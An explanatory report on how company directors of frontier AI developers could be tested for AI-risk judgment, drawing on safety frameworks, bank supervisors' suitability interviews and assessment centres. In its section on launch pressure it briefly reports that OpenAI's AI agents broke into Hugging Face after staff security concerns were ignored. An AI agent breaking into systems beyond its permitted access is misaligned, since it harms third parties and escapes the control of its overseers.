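# Testing the AI risk judgment of company directors: interviews, case exercises and crisis simulations

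## What directors of AI developers have to judge, and what a test could show

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other companies, it has a board of directors that appoints and dismisses the chief executive, supervises management and makes the few decisions that are too large for management alone. In most industries those decisions concern money, mergers and succession, but directors of a frontier developer may also have to decide what to do when a new model seems able to help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

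Companies tend to choose directors for their careers and reputations. Some employers and regulators in other fields also question candidates in person, set them work-like exercises or put them through a simulated crisis. Whether any of these methods could show how someone would judge AI risk as a director depends first on what directors of AI developers get to decide. They decide less than one might expect.

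### What reaches the board, and what it can block

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives ordinarily decide whether to launch a model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated stand-in then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The check on that decision is a Safety and Security Committee within the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but if it does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

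*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. The board must explicitly approve the assessment when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve it too. This argument is awkward to leave to directors because every competitor can also make it, and it grows stronger the faster everyone releases. The board's role in other cases is vaguer. A board committee helps to oversee model safety and security, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme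 on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for deferring to the board on a release.

Corporate law gives Anthropic's directors some protection when they say no. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight to give each. It is less clear how much support a dissenting director would have. The trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule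 the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Whatever their formal powers, directors do not test models themselves. They rely on summaries of test results, risk assessments and launch plans, mostly written by management. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode does not show a board stopping a dangerous model. But it is the best-known case of directors at a frontier developer acting against a chief executive, and anyone who joins such a board today knows the outcome.

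### Dangerous-capability tests and safety frameworks

The rules a director would apply come mainly from the company's own safety framework, a published policy stating which capability levels require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies. Most work in roughly the same way. The developer picks the threats it takes most seriously, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each threat, it sets a capability threshold, which is something a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become severe. It then tests the model, typically during training and both before and after release. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect the model's files more closely against theft and limit what users can get out of it. Nine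 of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment when the safeguards are not ready, and eight for halting development.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result suggesting that a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Some tests use written questions, and evaluators compare the model's answers with experts' answers. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much further novices get on a task with the model's help than without it. Anthropic has also measured how well a model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen. All of these tests stop well short of the harm itself, so somebody has to infer from a score what a malicious user could do. The score may also be too low, since testers who prompt a model clumsily will miss abilities that a determined user would find. Seven of the twelve policies address this problem,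 which specialists call capability elicitation.

The thresholds also leave room for argument. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's counterpart, in the version METR quotes, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Someone has to judge from the test results whether a model's help is "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI once described models such as deep research, before it added safeguards, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

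### An unclear finding and a launch that others want

A dangerous-capability finding can leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold or is only close to it. Suppose a director learns, a week before a planned launch, that novices with access to the new model did better at two stages of a laboratory task than novices without it. The trial was small, a written test found no change from the previous model, and one tester thinks the team ran out of time.

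A director with good judgment first asks how hard the testers tried, what the doubtful tester would do with two more weeks, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the data. The director then has to weigh two possible errors. Holding back a harmless model loses the company money and perhaps its lead, while releasing a dangerous one may kill people. The company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its files. Besides approving or refusing the release, a board could ask for one more test and decide beforehand which result would stop the launch, or it could accept a release to a small group of customers. If the other directors settle for less than the evidence calls for, a director with good judgment tells them so, puts the objection in the minutes and takes it to whoever still has the power to act.

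Pressure to launch is a different problem, because the evidence may be clear enough and the difficulty comes from other people. In a case Sharma sketches, customers have been promised delivery, the company has reserved computing capacity, the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter. Something like this seems to have happened already. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the testing then lacked appropriate security checks. Staff concerns about cybersecurity had gone unheeded months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Stock markets add to the pressure. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares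 in November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the new pressure for profits as a test of the company's commitment to its mission.

Much of what a director should do about such pressure is routine. Sharma recommends that the board have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before it approves any launch, so that directors know which bills continue and what happens to cash and pay. Directors can then check any claim that a delay would ruin the company. The board should consider the safety evidence separately, before anyone looks at the sales forecast. If the board pauses the launch, it should state what has to change before work resumes. If someone overrides the pause, that person's name and reasons should be recorded before the release. Dissent is the hard part, because a director may have to cast the only no vote in front of a chief executive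 whom they like and will have to work with next month.

The cautious answer can be wrong in either situation. A director who blocks every release at any hint of danger is following a rule rather than using judgment, and executives would soon learn to keep doubtful cases away from that director. This matters for test design because a candidate who guesses that the assessors want caution can easily give cautious answers.

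### Knowledge, reasoning and conduct

A director can fail in these situations by not knowing enough, for example about what an uplift trial is or what the company's framework requires it to do. Another director might know all this and still reason badly, for instance by taking a test that found nothing as proof that there was nothing to find. A third might know the field, reason well and see that the launch should wait, but keep quiet because the chief executive is angry and everyone else has nodded. This is a failure of conduct under pressure, and more study would do little to fix it.

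A degree or certificate is mainly evidence of knowledge. Passing an examination takes some reasoning, but the questions usually have settled answers, and no one is trying to lead the candidate to a wrong one. Knowledge is still worth checking. Lawyers at Alston & Bird argue in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies lack directors fluent enough in AI to oversee its use, though they are writing about companies in general, not frontier developers.

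A director's CV can provide some evidence of judgment. Anthropic introduced a new director, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan, as someone who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 novel medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That work surely involved making decisions on unclear evidence. But the figure includes only medicines that were approved. It doesn't show which ones Narasimhan stopped, on what evidence or against whose wishes, and many colleagues share the credit for the successes. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic named "sound judgment" as the standard it looks for in trustees. That is the right standard, and outsiders can examine Bernanke's conduct because the Federal Reserve eventually publishes transcripts of its policy meetings, including those held during the 2008 financial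 crisis. Hardly any other candidates for the board of an AI company have left such a record.

### Three ways of testing, and how to tell whether a test works

Where no such record exists, assessors have to create a situation in which they can watch the candidate. In a suitability interview, a supervisor questions a proposed director to check whether they are fit for the post, as bank supervisors do. In a case exercise, the candidate works through documents and then decides, presents or negotiates while trained assessors observe and rate them. Case exercises are usually run as part of a set, called an assessment centre. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. A wargame adds opposing players whose choices change what happens next.

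Anyone relying on the scores would want to know their reliability, which is how far a score would stay the same with other assessors, exercises or occasions. They would also want to know the predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores give no guide to performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

A driving test is unreliable if a learner who passes with one examiner would have failed with another while driving the same way. If all examiners agree but the learners with the best marks later crash as often as those with the worst, the test is reliable but has no predictive validity. An unreliable test cannot have high predictive validity, because a score that is mostly luck cannot predict much.

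Crashes are common enough to count, but a single board may rule on only a handful of doubtful findings. Its members decide as a group, and when they delay a launch, nobody learns what would have happened without the delay. Researchers would therefore have little evidence of directors' later performance to check even a carefully built test against.

### The position in December 2026

The newest American commitments give directors more duties but do not address how well they would perform them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do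 and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the auditors have no deadline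 for finishing and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. Some committees may well hold their first review before an audit is complete.

The most useful part for directors is probably the line of reporting. A committee that hears from an outside auditor relies less on management's account, and that reliance was the weak point at OpenAI in 2023. Mascellino's summary of the Accord includes no qualification, interview or exercise for the committee's members, and no power for them to stop a launch. There is also little to make a company keep the commitments. President Trump called them "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. The government task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The task force may allow the industry to set up a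 self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could in principle write requirements for directors too.

Binding rules exist elsewhere, but the provisions METR quotes cover frameworks, not the people who oversee them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. It is uncertain whether any regulator or developer already puts prospective directors of AI companies through interviews or exercises of the kind described above. A company could do so while recruiting and never announce it. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to make very much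 about their governance public. Banks have less discretion because their supervisors can interview proposed directors themselves.

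## Suitability interviews by bank supervisors

Bank supervisors have written down how they question proposed directors, so their interviews are an obvious model for testing the directors of a frontier developer. Long interviews about competence are fairly recent even in banking. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks until 2013, used to check mainly that candidates were honest, and left the bank to judge their competence. It began to interview some candidates in depth after the financial crisis of 2007–09, according to Slaughter and May's *SMF interviews at the PRA and FCA* (2021), a law firm's guide for candidates.

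Two regulators have since replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether directors of the largest banks are suitable, and national authorities such as De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, decide on most appointments at smaller banks. All these authorities treat the suitability interview as one step in a longer assessment, and most candidates are not interviewed.

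### From the file to the decision to interview

Banks have the main responsibility for choosing suitable people. Under the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), the bank submits a questionnaire, the candidate's CV and its own confirmation that the candidate can do the job. The ECB then assesses the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, and time for the work, as well as whether the board as a whole knows enough. A candidate who meets the ECB's thresholds for experience normally counts as experienced enough, and the ECB looks more closely only at those who fall short or whose post needs special expertise. Candidates can therefore meet the experience requirement through their years in senior posts, before any interview.

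Many assessment files lack detail. In its slides for financial firms, *Information meeting on fit and proper assessments* (2026), the Dutch supervisor DNB complains of self-assessments that merely refer to a CV. It wants clear examples of how the person behaved in earlier posts. It also receives skills tables in which a firm has rated everything "Expert". These tables lead to more questions and delay the process.

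DNB next checks the candidate's past by asking the Dutch markets regulator, the tax authorities and the public prosecutor for information, searching public sources and, where relevant, contacting supervisors abroad. It looks for convictions, bankruptcies, tax penalties, trouble with other regulators and matters such as a dispute with an employer. Most of these do not automatically lead to a negative opinion if the candidate has reported them. DNB considers how serious the matter was, how long ago it happened, whether the candidate volunteered it and how they now explain it. A candidate's account of an old mistake is some evidence of their judgment, and DNB can compare it with the records.

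The decision to interview depends mostly on the post. The ECB must interview new chief executives and new board chairs at stand-alone banks and at the top bank of each group. It can make exceptions, for example for a new chief executive who already sits on the board or has had a recent interview. For everyone else the interview is optional, and the ECB may use it when it has a specific concern. DNB decides case by case but is more likely to interview future chief executives and chairs. The FCA varies its scrutiny with the candidate's history and the harm the firm could cause. According to its *How we assess senior management function applications*, the FCA is likely to interview the chief executive, chair, senior independent director, chief risk officer and head of compliance of a large listed firm. Slaughter and May also expects the PRA to interview the chairs of a bank's risk and audit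 committees.

A frontier developer that copied the ECB's mandatory rule would therefore only have to interview its chief executive and chair, and could leave out the people who review safety. The nearest equivalent of a bank's risk committee chair is the head of the board committee that reviews test results and safeguards. British supervisors interview for such posts more often, so their practice is the better model in this respect.

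### What happens in the interview

The ECB normally starts with an "informative" interview, which covers all aspects of a candidate's suitability. The panel asks what the candidate would be responsible for, what the main risks to the bank are and how the candidate would deal with them. It may also test whether the candidate can find the important problems in the bank's accounts and tell whether its controls work. If concerns remain, the ECB holds a second, "specific" interview about the facts behind them, such as a dismissal, a pending court case or signs that the candidate has not been open with a regulator. It can go straight to a specific interview when the file already shows the problem.

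The candidate receives written notice, and the panel may send documents in advance. The ECB chooses interviewers who are senior enough and have no conflict of interest. A candidate may bring a lawyer, although few are expected to. Staff may record the conversation, or write minutes for the candidate to agree and sign. For a specific interview, the ECB normally makes a record and sends it to the candidate for agreement.

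Dutch interviews are less formal. DNB's *Initial assessment* (2016), a factsheet last updated in 2022, describes "an open and frank discussion" with two or three officials, typically lasting no more than 90 minutes. One official is a specialist in these assessments, and the others supervise the institution and so know its problems. If the first interview is inconclusive, DNB holds a second with different officials, always including a senior manager, and tells the candidate beforehand why. Using new interviewers is sensible, since the first panel may find it hard to drop an opinion it has already formed.

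In Britain too, an interview lasts about 90 minutes. According to Slaughter and May, officials take minutes at the first interview but do not record it, and they hold a second, recorded interview if necessary. The panel includes supervisors and authorisation staff from the regulator, often with a senior adviser and sometimes a technical specialist. The FCA may use a new panel for the second interview when it wants an independent view.

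Candidates for executive posts get the most detailed questions. Non-executive directors, who oversee the executives but do not run the business, must show that they understand the firm and are able and willing to challenge the executives. In an interview, a candidate can easily claim to be willing without being so.

The FCA tells candidates beforehand which areas it wants to explore in the interview. DNB publishes sample questions and encourages candidates to read internal documents and meet the institution's directors first. This preparation is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether candidates understand the institution, but it makes the interview less useful for learning how they would react to something unexpected. Coaching and AI-written answers make this problem worse.

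### Approval, conditions, refusal and appeal

After the interview, officials consider the answers together with the file. They can approve the candidate, approve with conditions or refuse, and the bank can withdraw the application before they decide. European guidelines allow supervisors four months for the whole assessment. The FCA has three months but may pause this period while it waits for information or an interview.

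The ECB may impose a condition only if it could otherwise have refused the candidate. The shortcoming must be easy to fix, and the condition must be specific and have a deadline, ideally no more than six months away if the person has already started. Some conditions keep the candidate out of the post until the bank has met them. Others let the candidate start, but the approval lapses if the bank misses the deadline. The ECB can also attach an obligation, such as reporting on a pending court case, and a breach of it does not automatically end the approval.

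For an AI company, a condition could require training for a candidate who reasons well but has never read a dangerous-capability evaluation. A condition would not work for someone who tends to give way to a forceful chief executive, because nobody could check in six months whether the habit had gone.

Candidates have some protection against a panel's mistakes. Before the ECB refuses someone, or imposes a condition the parties have not already agreed to, it must give the bank and, where relevant, the candidate at least two weeks to respond. They usually respond in writing, and this can change the decision. DNB explains a negative outcome to the candidate first and then to the institution. The institution can comment on a provisional decision and later object and appeal. DNB has also appointed two outside counsellors who take complaints about how it treated someone.

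In Britain, a firm or candidate can challenge a refusal at a tribunal. The FCA must give its reasons to both and publish a record of the decision. A supervisor therefore has to explain its doubts in terms that others can examine. For example, "We did not think she would stand up to the chief executive" is a weak reason unless the notes include the answers that led the panel to think so.

### Refusals and withdrawals

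DNB carries out about 2,000 assessments a year, for pension funds, insurers and other financial firms as well as banks. It holds interviews in 10–15% of them, or roughly 200 to 300 cases. Between 3% and 5% of all assessments end negatively, or 60 to 100 people, and about 25 approvals a year carry a condition. Even if every negative outcome followed an interview, at least half of those interviewed must have passed. DNB does not say how many negative outcomes resulted from the interview rather than from something in the file.

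British regulators interview a smaller share of candidates for senior management posts, around 5% according to a 2020 PRA count cited by Slaughter and May. The FCA's *Theme 1*, a page of statistics on its authorisation work, shows that most applications succeed and that unsuccessful ones are withdrawn more often than refused. Withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26. The FCA doesn't break these figures down to show success rates for senior managers or for those it interviewed.

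A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a regulator is lenient, because candidates who expect to fail have good reason to withdraw first. A published refusal can follow someone for the rest of their career. Slaughter and May says one merit of the two-stage interview is that a regulator can voice serious concerns after the first round and give the candidate a chance to withdraw. Suppose one supervisor refuses two candidates in a hundred and ten more withdraw after a difficult interview, while another refuses eight in a hundred and nobody withdraws. The first may have kept more people out despite its lower refusal rate.

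Adding withdrawals to refusals doesn't solve the problem, because people also withdraw when they take another job or the bank changes its plans. The totals also leave out anyone a bank decided not to put forward because it expected the regulator to object. The FCA attributes the recent fall in withdrawals to clearer guidance and better-prepared applicants. That is plausible, but the fall could also reflect a change in how hard the regulator pressed.

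Judging how strict the interviews are requires knowing why each application ended and what the panel had concluded by then. A regulator of AI companies could record both from the start. It would still not know whether the people it turned away would have made poor directors, because they never served on the board.

### Paul Flowers and the Co-operative Bank

The best-known embarrassment for this kind of interview is the 2010 approval of Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local politician with little banking experience, as chair of Britain's Co-operative Bank. In 2013 the bank disclosed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers left. That November the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked him for the bank's total assets. He answered £3 billion, but the correct figure was about £47 billion.

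The committee then asked how such a person had become chair of a bank. It heard that the FSA had interviewed Flowers for about 90 minutes before approving him. References from his earlier posts were missing. He had also done well in psychometric tests (standardised tests of reasoning and personality) when the bank was choosing its chair. The regulator essentially defended its decision by saying it had assessed him to lead a board whose other members, including experienced deputy chairs, would supply the banking knowledge.

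This defence is partly right, because supervisors do consider a board's collective knowledge, and many bankers lack the skill of running a meeting. But a chair who is wrong about the size of the bank by a factor of about fifteen cannot tell when the experts around the table are mistaken. The psychometric results were no substitute for knowing the bank, since such tests do not cover a bank's assets, and someone can reason well in general while knowing very little about the institution they oversee.

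The case is weaker evidence against interviews than it appears. Much of the bank's trouble came from loans it had taken on in a merger in 2009, before Flowers became chair, so a better interview in 2010 would not have prevented it. Nobody knows how he would have answered a question about total assets in 2010, when he had time to prepare. The public also never hears about the candidates whom good interviews kept out. But the case does show that a panel can interview someone for an hour and a half and approve them without establishing that they know the basic facts.

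Britain introduced a stricter system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in 2016. Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities, which gives interviewers something specific to ask about. Regulators expect firms to obtain references from a candidate's previous regulated employers and to report any employer that refuses. Slaughter and May also report that the PRA strengthened its panels and that candidates increasingly find interviewers well informed.

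Regulators also made the opposite mistake. The PRA has acknowledged that some interviews of non-executive directors between the financial crisis and 2016 put too much weight on detailed technical knowledge. An AI regulator could easily do the same after its first scandal by filling interviews with questions about model training that a good director could leave to someone else.

### The rules in 2026

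The ECB's interview rules, set out in its 2021 guide to fit and proper assessments, still apply. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it had reviewed about 130 of its supervisory publications and was dropping around 40. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reproduces the list of dropped publications, and the guide is not on it. A month later the ECB relied on the guide in *Fit and proper* (2026), its instructions to banks on reporting new facts about directors. Such guides are not binding; the legal requirements come from European directives and the national laws that implement them.

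The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Banking Authority (EBA) are revising the guidelines under those directives. They published a draft in February 2026, and the EBA took comments on it until 25 May (EBA, 2026). The 2021 version, which the EBA lists as in force, applies until a new one replaces it.

In their draft, ESMA and EBA (2026) tell supervisors to use interviews for large institutions "where appropriate", and for others according to risk. Interviews could also help supervisors reassess a director already in office, particularly when they have serious concerns. In countries that check directors only after they have started work, large institutions would have to apply at least 30 working days before a new executive director or chair takes up the post, according to EBA's *Public Hearing* (2026). This would give the supervisor time to raise doubts while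 the bank could still choose someone else.

The draft discusses AI as something a bank uses. ESMA and EBA say it is essential for the board to understand AI applications and their risks thoroughly. They would require the board collectively to understand information technology and security, including the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. One knowledgeable director might therefore be enough, provided the others can follow the discussion. These requirements do not cover whether a director could interpret a test of whether an AI model helps users make biological weapons.

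The draft's list of skills comes closer to what such a director needs. It describes judgement as the ability to weigh data and courses of action and reach a logical conclusion, and decisiveness as taking timely, well-informed decisions. Another entry, "customer and quality-oriented", includes withholding consent from a product when a director cannot gauge its risks because they do not understand its design or basic assumptions. That would be a good rule for a model launch. But the list leaves open how assessors would recognise these skills in an answer.

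ESMA and EBA also say that supervisors should share information about withdrawn applications, so a candidate who left one assessment early could not simply start again in another country. Supervisors may also attend board meetings as observers to see how well the board functions. ESMA and EBA intend this as a check on the whole board, but a supervisor who observes a difficult meeting will also learn which directors ask questions.

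Britain is moving towards fewer checks in advance. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to a consultation, proposes letting regulators exempt some senior posts from prior approval. A firm would assess candidates for those posts itself and then notify the regulator. Regulators could still require prior approval at particular firms. The deadline for approval decisions would fall from three months to two. Most respondents supported fewer prior approvals, but a minority feared that firms would make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters.

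Firms could also apply for an approval with conditions or a time limit. Regulators rarely impose these now because doing so triggers formal notices that can stigmatise the candidate. The notification and conditions proposals need an act of parliament, which the government said in April it would introduce when parliamentary time allowed.

### Hypothetical and past-conduct questions

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers use a fixed scoring scale. Suitability interviews do not always work this way. The ECB wants its interviews to be "orderly and structured", but its guide sets neither common questions nor a scale. British regulators reject a "one size fits all" approach and may test different candidates on different criteria. This flexibility lets a panel follow up anything odd in a candidate's file, but it also makes candidates hard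 to compare. Studies of ordinary hiring mostly find that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

Structured interviews mainly use two kinds of question. In a hypothetical question, the interviewer describes a situation and asks what the candidate would do. The psychologist Gary Latham and colleagues introduced this form in 1980 as the "situational interview". In a past-conduct question, the interviewer asks what the candidate did in a similar real situation. The psychologist Tom Janz described an interview based on these questions in 1982.

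Hypothetical questions give every candidate the same facts, so the panel can compare the answers directly. They work even for candidates who have never sat on a board. Their weakness is that candidates describe what they intend to do, or what they think the panel wants to hear. A question such as "Would you delay an unsafe launch?" is useless because only one answer is acceptable. A good question poses a dilemma with a respectable reason for each option, so the candidate has to give something up.

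When a panel asks about a candidate's past conduct, it can press for details or call a former colleague. A candidate who once delayed a product despite pressure to release it has given stronger evidence than one who only promises to do so. But people tend to remember their own part too favourably. Some candidates have never faced a comparable decision, and others cannot discuss theirs because it is confidential. The accounts are also hard to compare, since a modest objection to a frightening boss may have taken more courage than a dramatic stand with the whole board's support.

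For both kinds, the designers write the scoring scale before the first interview. They usually start by asking people who know the job for real examples of someone handling a problem well or badly. They use these examples to write the question and then short descriptions, called anchors, of a weak, a middling and a strong answer. On a five-point scale, the anchors describe scores of 1, 3 and 5, and interviewers give a 2 or 4 to answers that fall in between.

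Each interviewer takes notes and scores the answer alone before the panel talks. If two give a 4 and the third gives a 2, they go back to what the candidate said. Perhaps the third noticed that the candidate said "we" throughout and never explained who had raised the objection. Without scoring anchors, the panel tends to discuss whether the candidate was impressive, and the most senior member's view is likely to prevail.

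### Two questions about AI risk

A panel interviewing someone for the board of a frontier developer could ask this hypothetical question:

"You chair the board's safety committee. On Monday, testers report that a new model broke into three of ten practice networks without help, while the previous model broke into none. Your safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can attack networks that have ordinary defences, and the testers disagree about whether the practice networks had defences that strong. The chief executive wants to launch on Thursday with extra monitoring. A competitor released a similar model last week. What would you do before Thursday, and why?"

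The past-conduct question could be:

"Tell us about a time when people you worked with wanted to go ahead with something and you thought the evidence that it was safe was too weak. What did you know at the time, what did you do, and what happened?"

| Score | Hypothetical question | Past-conduct question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | Approves because the experts recommend it, or refuses because any risk is too much. Asks nothing about the tests. | Talks about principles or about what "we" did, or recalls having doubts and keeping quiet. |
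| 3 (middling) | Asks for more testing or an outside opinion, but cannot name a result that would change the decision, or say what should happen on Thursday if the answer has not arrived. | Describes a real case and raised the objection once, but dropped it when a superior disagreed, without having learned anything new. |
| 5 (strong) | Wants to hear from the testers on both sides. Names a test that could settle their disagreement and a result that would stop the launch. Compares the cost of delay with that of a mistaken release, considers releasing to a few customers first, and knows where to take an objection if management goes ahead anyway. | Explains the decision, the evidence and their own part in it. Says what they asked for, how they pursued it and what would have satisfied them. Admits what they got wrong and names someone who can confirm the account. |

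Neither scale rewards caution for its own sake. A candidate who would allow a restricted launch on Thursday can score as well as one who would wait, if the reasons are equally good. Similarly, a candidate can score as well for a past objection that turned out to be mistaken as for one that turned out to be right, if it was equally well reasoned. Interviewers may find this hard to stick to, because stories in which the doubter was right are more satisfying.

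The hypothetical question also has the flaw of revealing that the testers disagree. In a real board paper, that disagreement might be in a footnote, or management might have left it out, and the director would have to suspect that something was missing. The panel could withhold the fact and see whether the candidate asks what the testers thought, but this would not entirely fix the problem. Some candidates would miss the disagreement because they took the question at face value, as people in interviews tend to do.

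Both questions would need a trial before anyone relied on them. If experienced directors and testers cannot agree on what counts as a strong answer to the first, the anchors reflect only the opinion of whoever wrote them. This is a bigger worry for AI than for banking. Bank supervisors can draw on many bank failures, but there is no comparable record of AI launches that went wrong because a board misread a dangerous-capability finding.

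### What a panel can observe

An interview can probably identify a candidate who does not know the job. Twenty minutes of follow-up questions should show whether the candidate understands why a test that found nothing may have missed something, or knows who at the company can stop a release. The panel can also change one of the facts and hear how the candidate reasons. If told that the practice networks had excellent defences, a candidate who was reasoning from the evidence should become more worried, while one who had memorised a position may simply repeat it.

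Supervisors can also partly assess candour, because they can compare a candidate's answers with records from background checks. If a candidate describes leaving a job as a mutual decision but the former employer has reported a dismissal, the discrepancy is useful evidence about the candidate's candour. A company that interviewed its own candidates without comparable access to records would find this harder.

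Interviews are a weaker test of how a director would act under pressure from a board. Officials can be stern, and some candidates told Slaughter and May that their interviews were stressful. But candidates want to please interviewers who value independence, so sounding independent is easy, whereas being independent on a board may annoy the people whose approval the director wants. The candidate also speaks alone, for about an hour and a half, to people who may never meet them again. The panel cannot see whether the same person would read 200 pages the night before a meeting, notice a missing result, and raise it again after the chair has moved on.

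Questions about past conduct give supervisors some evidence of this, but only through the candidate's account and what former colleagues are willing to confirm. Supervisors could see it directly by observing a board meeting, as ESMA and EBA would allow, but by then the director would usually already have the job, and everyone in the room would know that the supervisor was watching.

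## Case exercises in assessment centres

In a case exercise, a candidate works through a long board paper or meets an actor playing an impatient chief executive, whereas an interview panel can only ask how the candidate would deal with either. Assessment centres combine several such exercises, usually over a day or more, and their overall scores predict later job performance to some extent. But 70 years of research suggest that the centres do not measure the separate qualities that assessors score, such as judgement or decisiveness.

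### From choosing spies to choosing managers

Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, traces assessment centres to the German armed forces, which began to select officers this way in the late 1920s. Three psychologists, a colonel and a medical officer watched each army candidate over two days as he ran an obstacle course, joined a discussion and taught soldiers a small task such as bending wire into a coat hanger. In one test the candidate pulled as hard as possible on an electrified spring while a hidden camera photographed his face.

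Britain adopted a version of the assessment centre to select officers early in the Second World War. The American Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, then used one to choose spies and saboteurs. Candidates spent three days on tests, interviews and exercises, including one in which they had to build a small structure while stooges undermined and criticised them. This is an early example of assessors putting candidates under social pressure instead of asking how they would cope with it.

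The telephone company AT&T brought the method into business with its Management Progress Study, which the psychologist Douglas Bray began in 1956. Over the next four years, his staff assessed 422 young men from the company's regional businesses. Each man spent three and a half days on interviews, written tests, a tray of documents, a group discussion and a small business game. The assessors then predicted whether he would reach middle management within ten years. The World Database of Happiness, under *Study Bray & Howard (1980)*, lists a question from a later round of ratings: "How likely is this person to solve a management problem in a novel way?"

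Bray and a colleague, Donald Grant, compared the predictions with the men's careers in 1965. Of the 103 men whom the assessors had expected to reach middle management, 42% had done so, against 7% of the 166 others. People often quote a more flattering figure from the same data, that the assessors had picked out 43 (78%) of the 55 men who reached middle management. The 42% is more relevant to a company choosing a director, because the company has to predict how a candidate with a good rating will turn out. It somewhat understates the assessors' accuracy, though, since some of the men had been assessed only five years earlier.

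AT&T never showed the ratings to the men's managers. If the managers had seen them, they might have given the highly rated men better assignments and promoted them sooner, and the ratings would then have partly caused the promotions they were meant to predict. Few employers repeat this precaution, because they pay for scores in order to use them.

The study is still limited as evidence about directors. Promotion depends on bosses' opinions, and the assessors may simply have shared the bosses' idea of what a manager looks like. Also, hardly any of the men reached the top. According to the database entry *Study Bray & Howard (1983)*, the researchers had lost 37% of the men by the final follow-up. Of the 266 who remained, a little over half had reached at least the third of seven management levels, which was normal for graduates. Three were vice-presidents, and none was president of a company.

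Other employers were slow to adopt assessment centres. Dewberry counts only 12 organisations using them in 1969, but hundreds in North America a few years later, after an article in *Harvard Business Review* publicised them.

### How designers build an assessment centre

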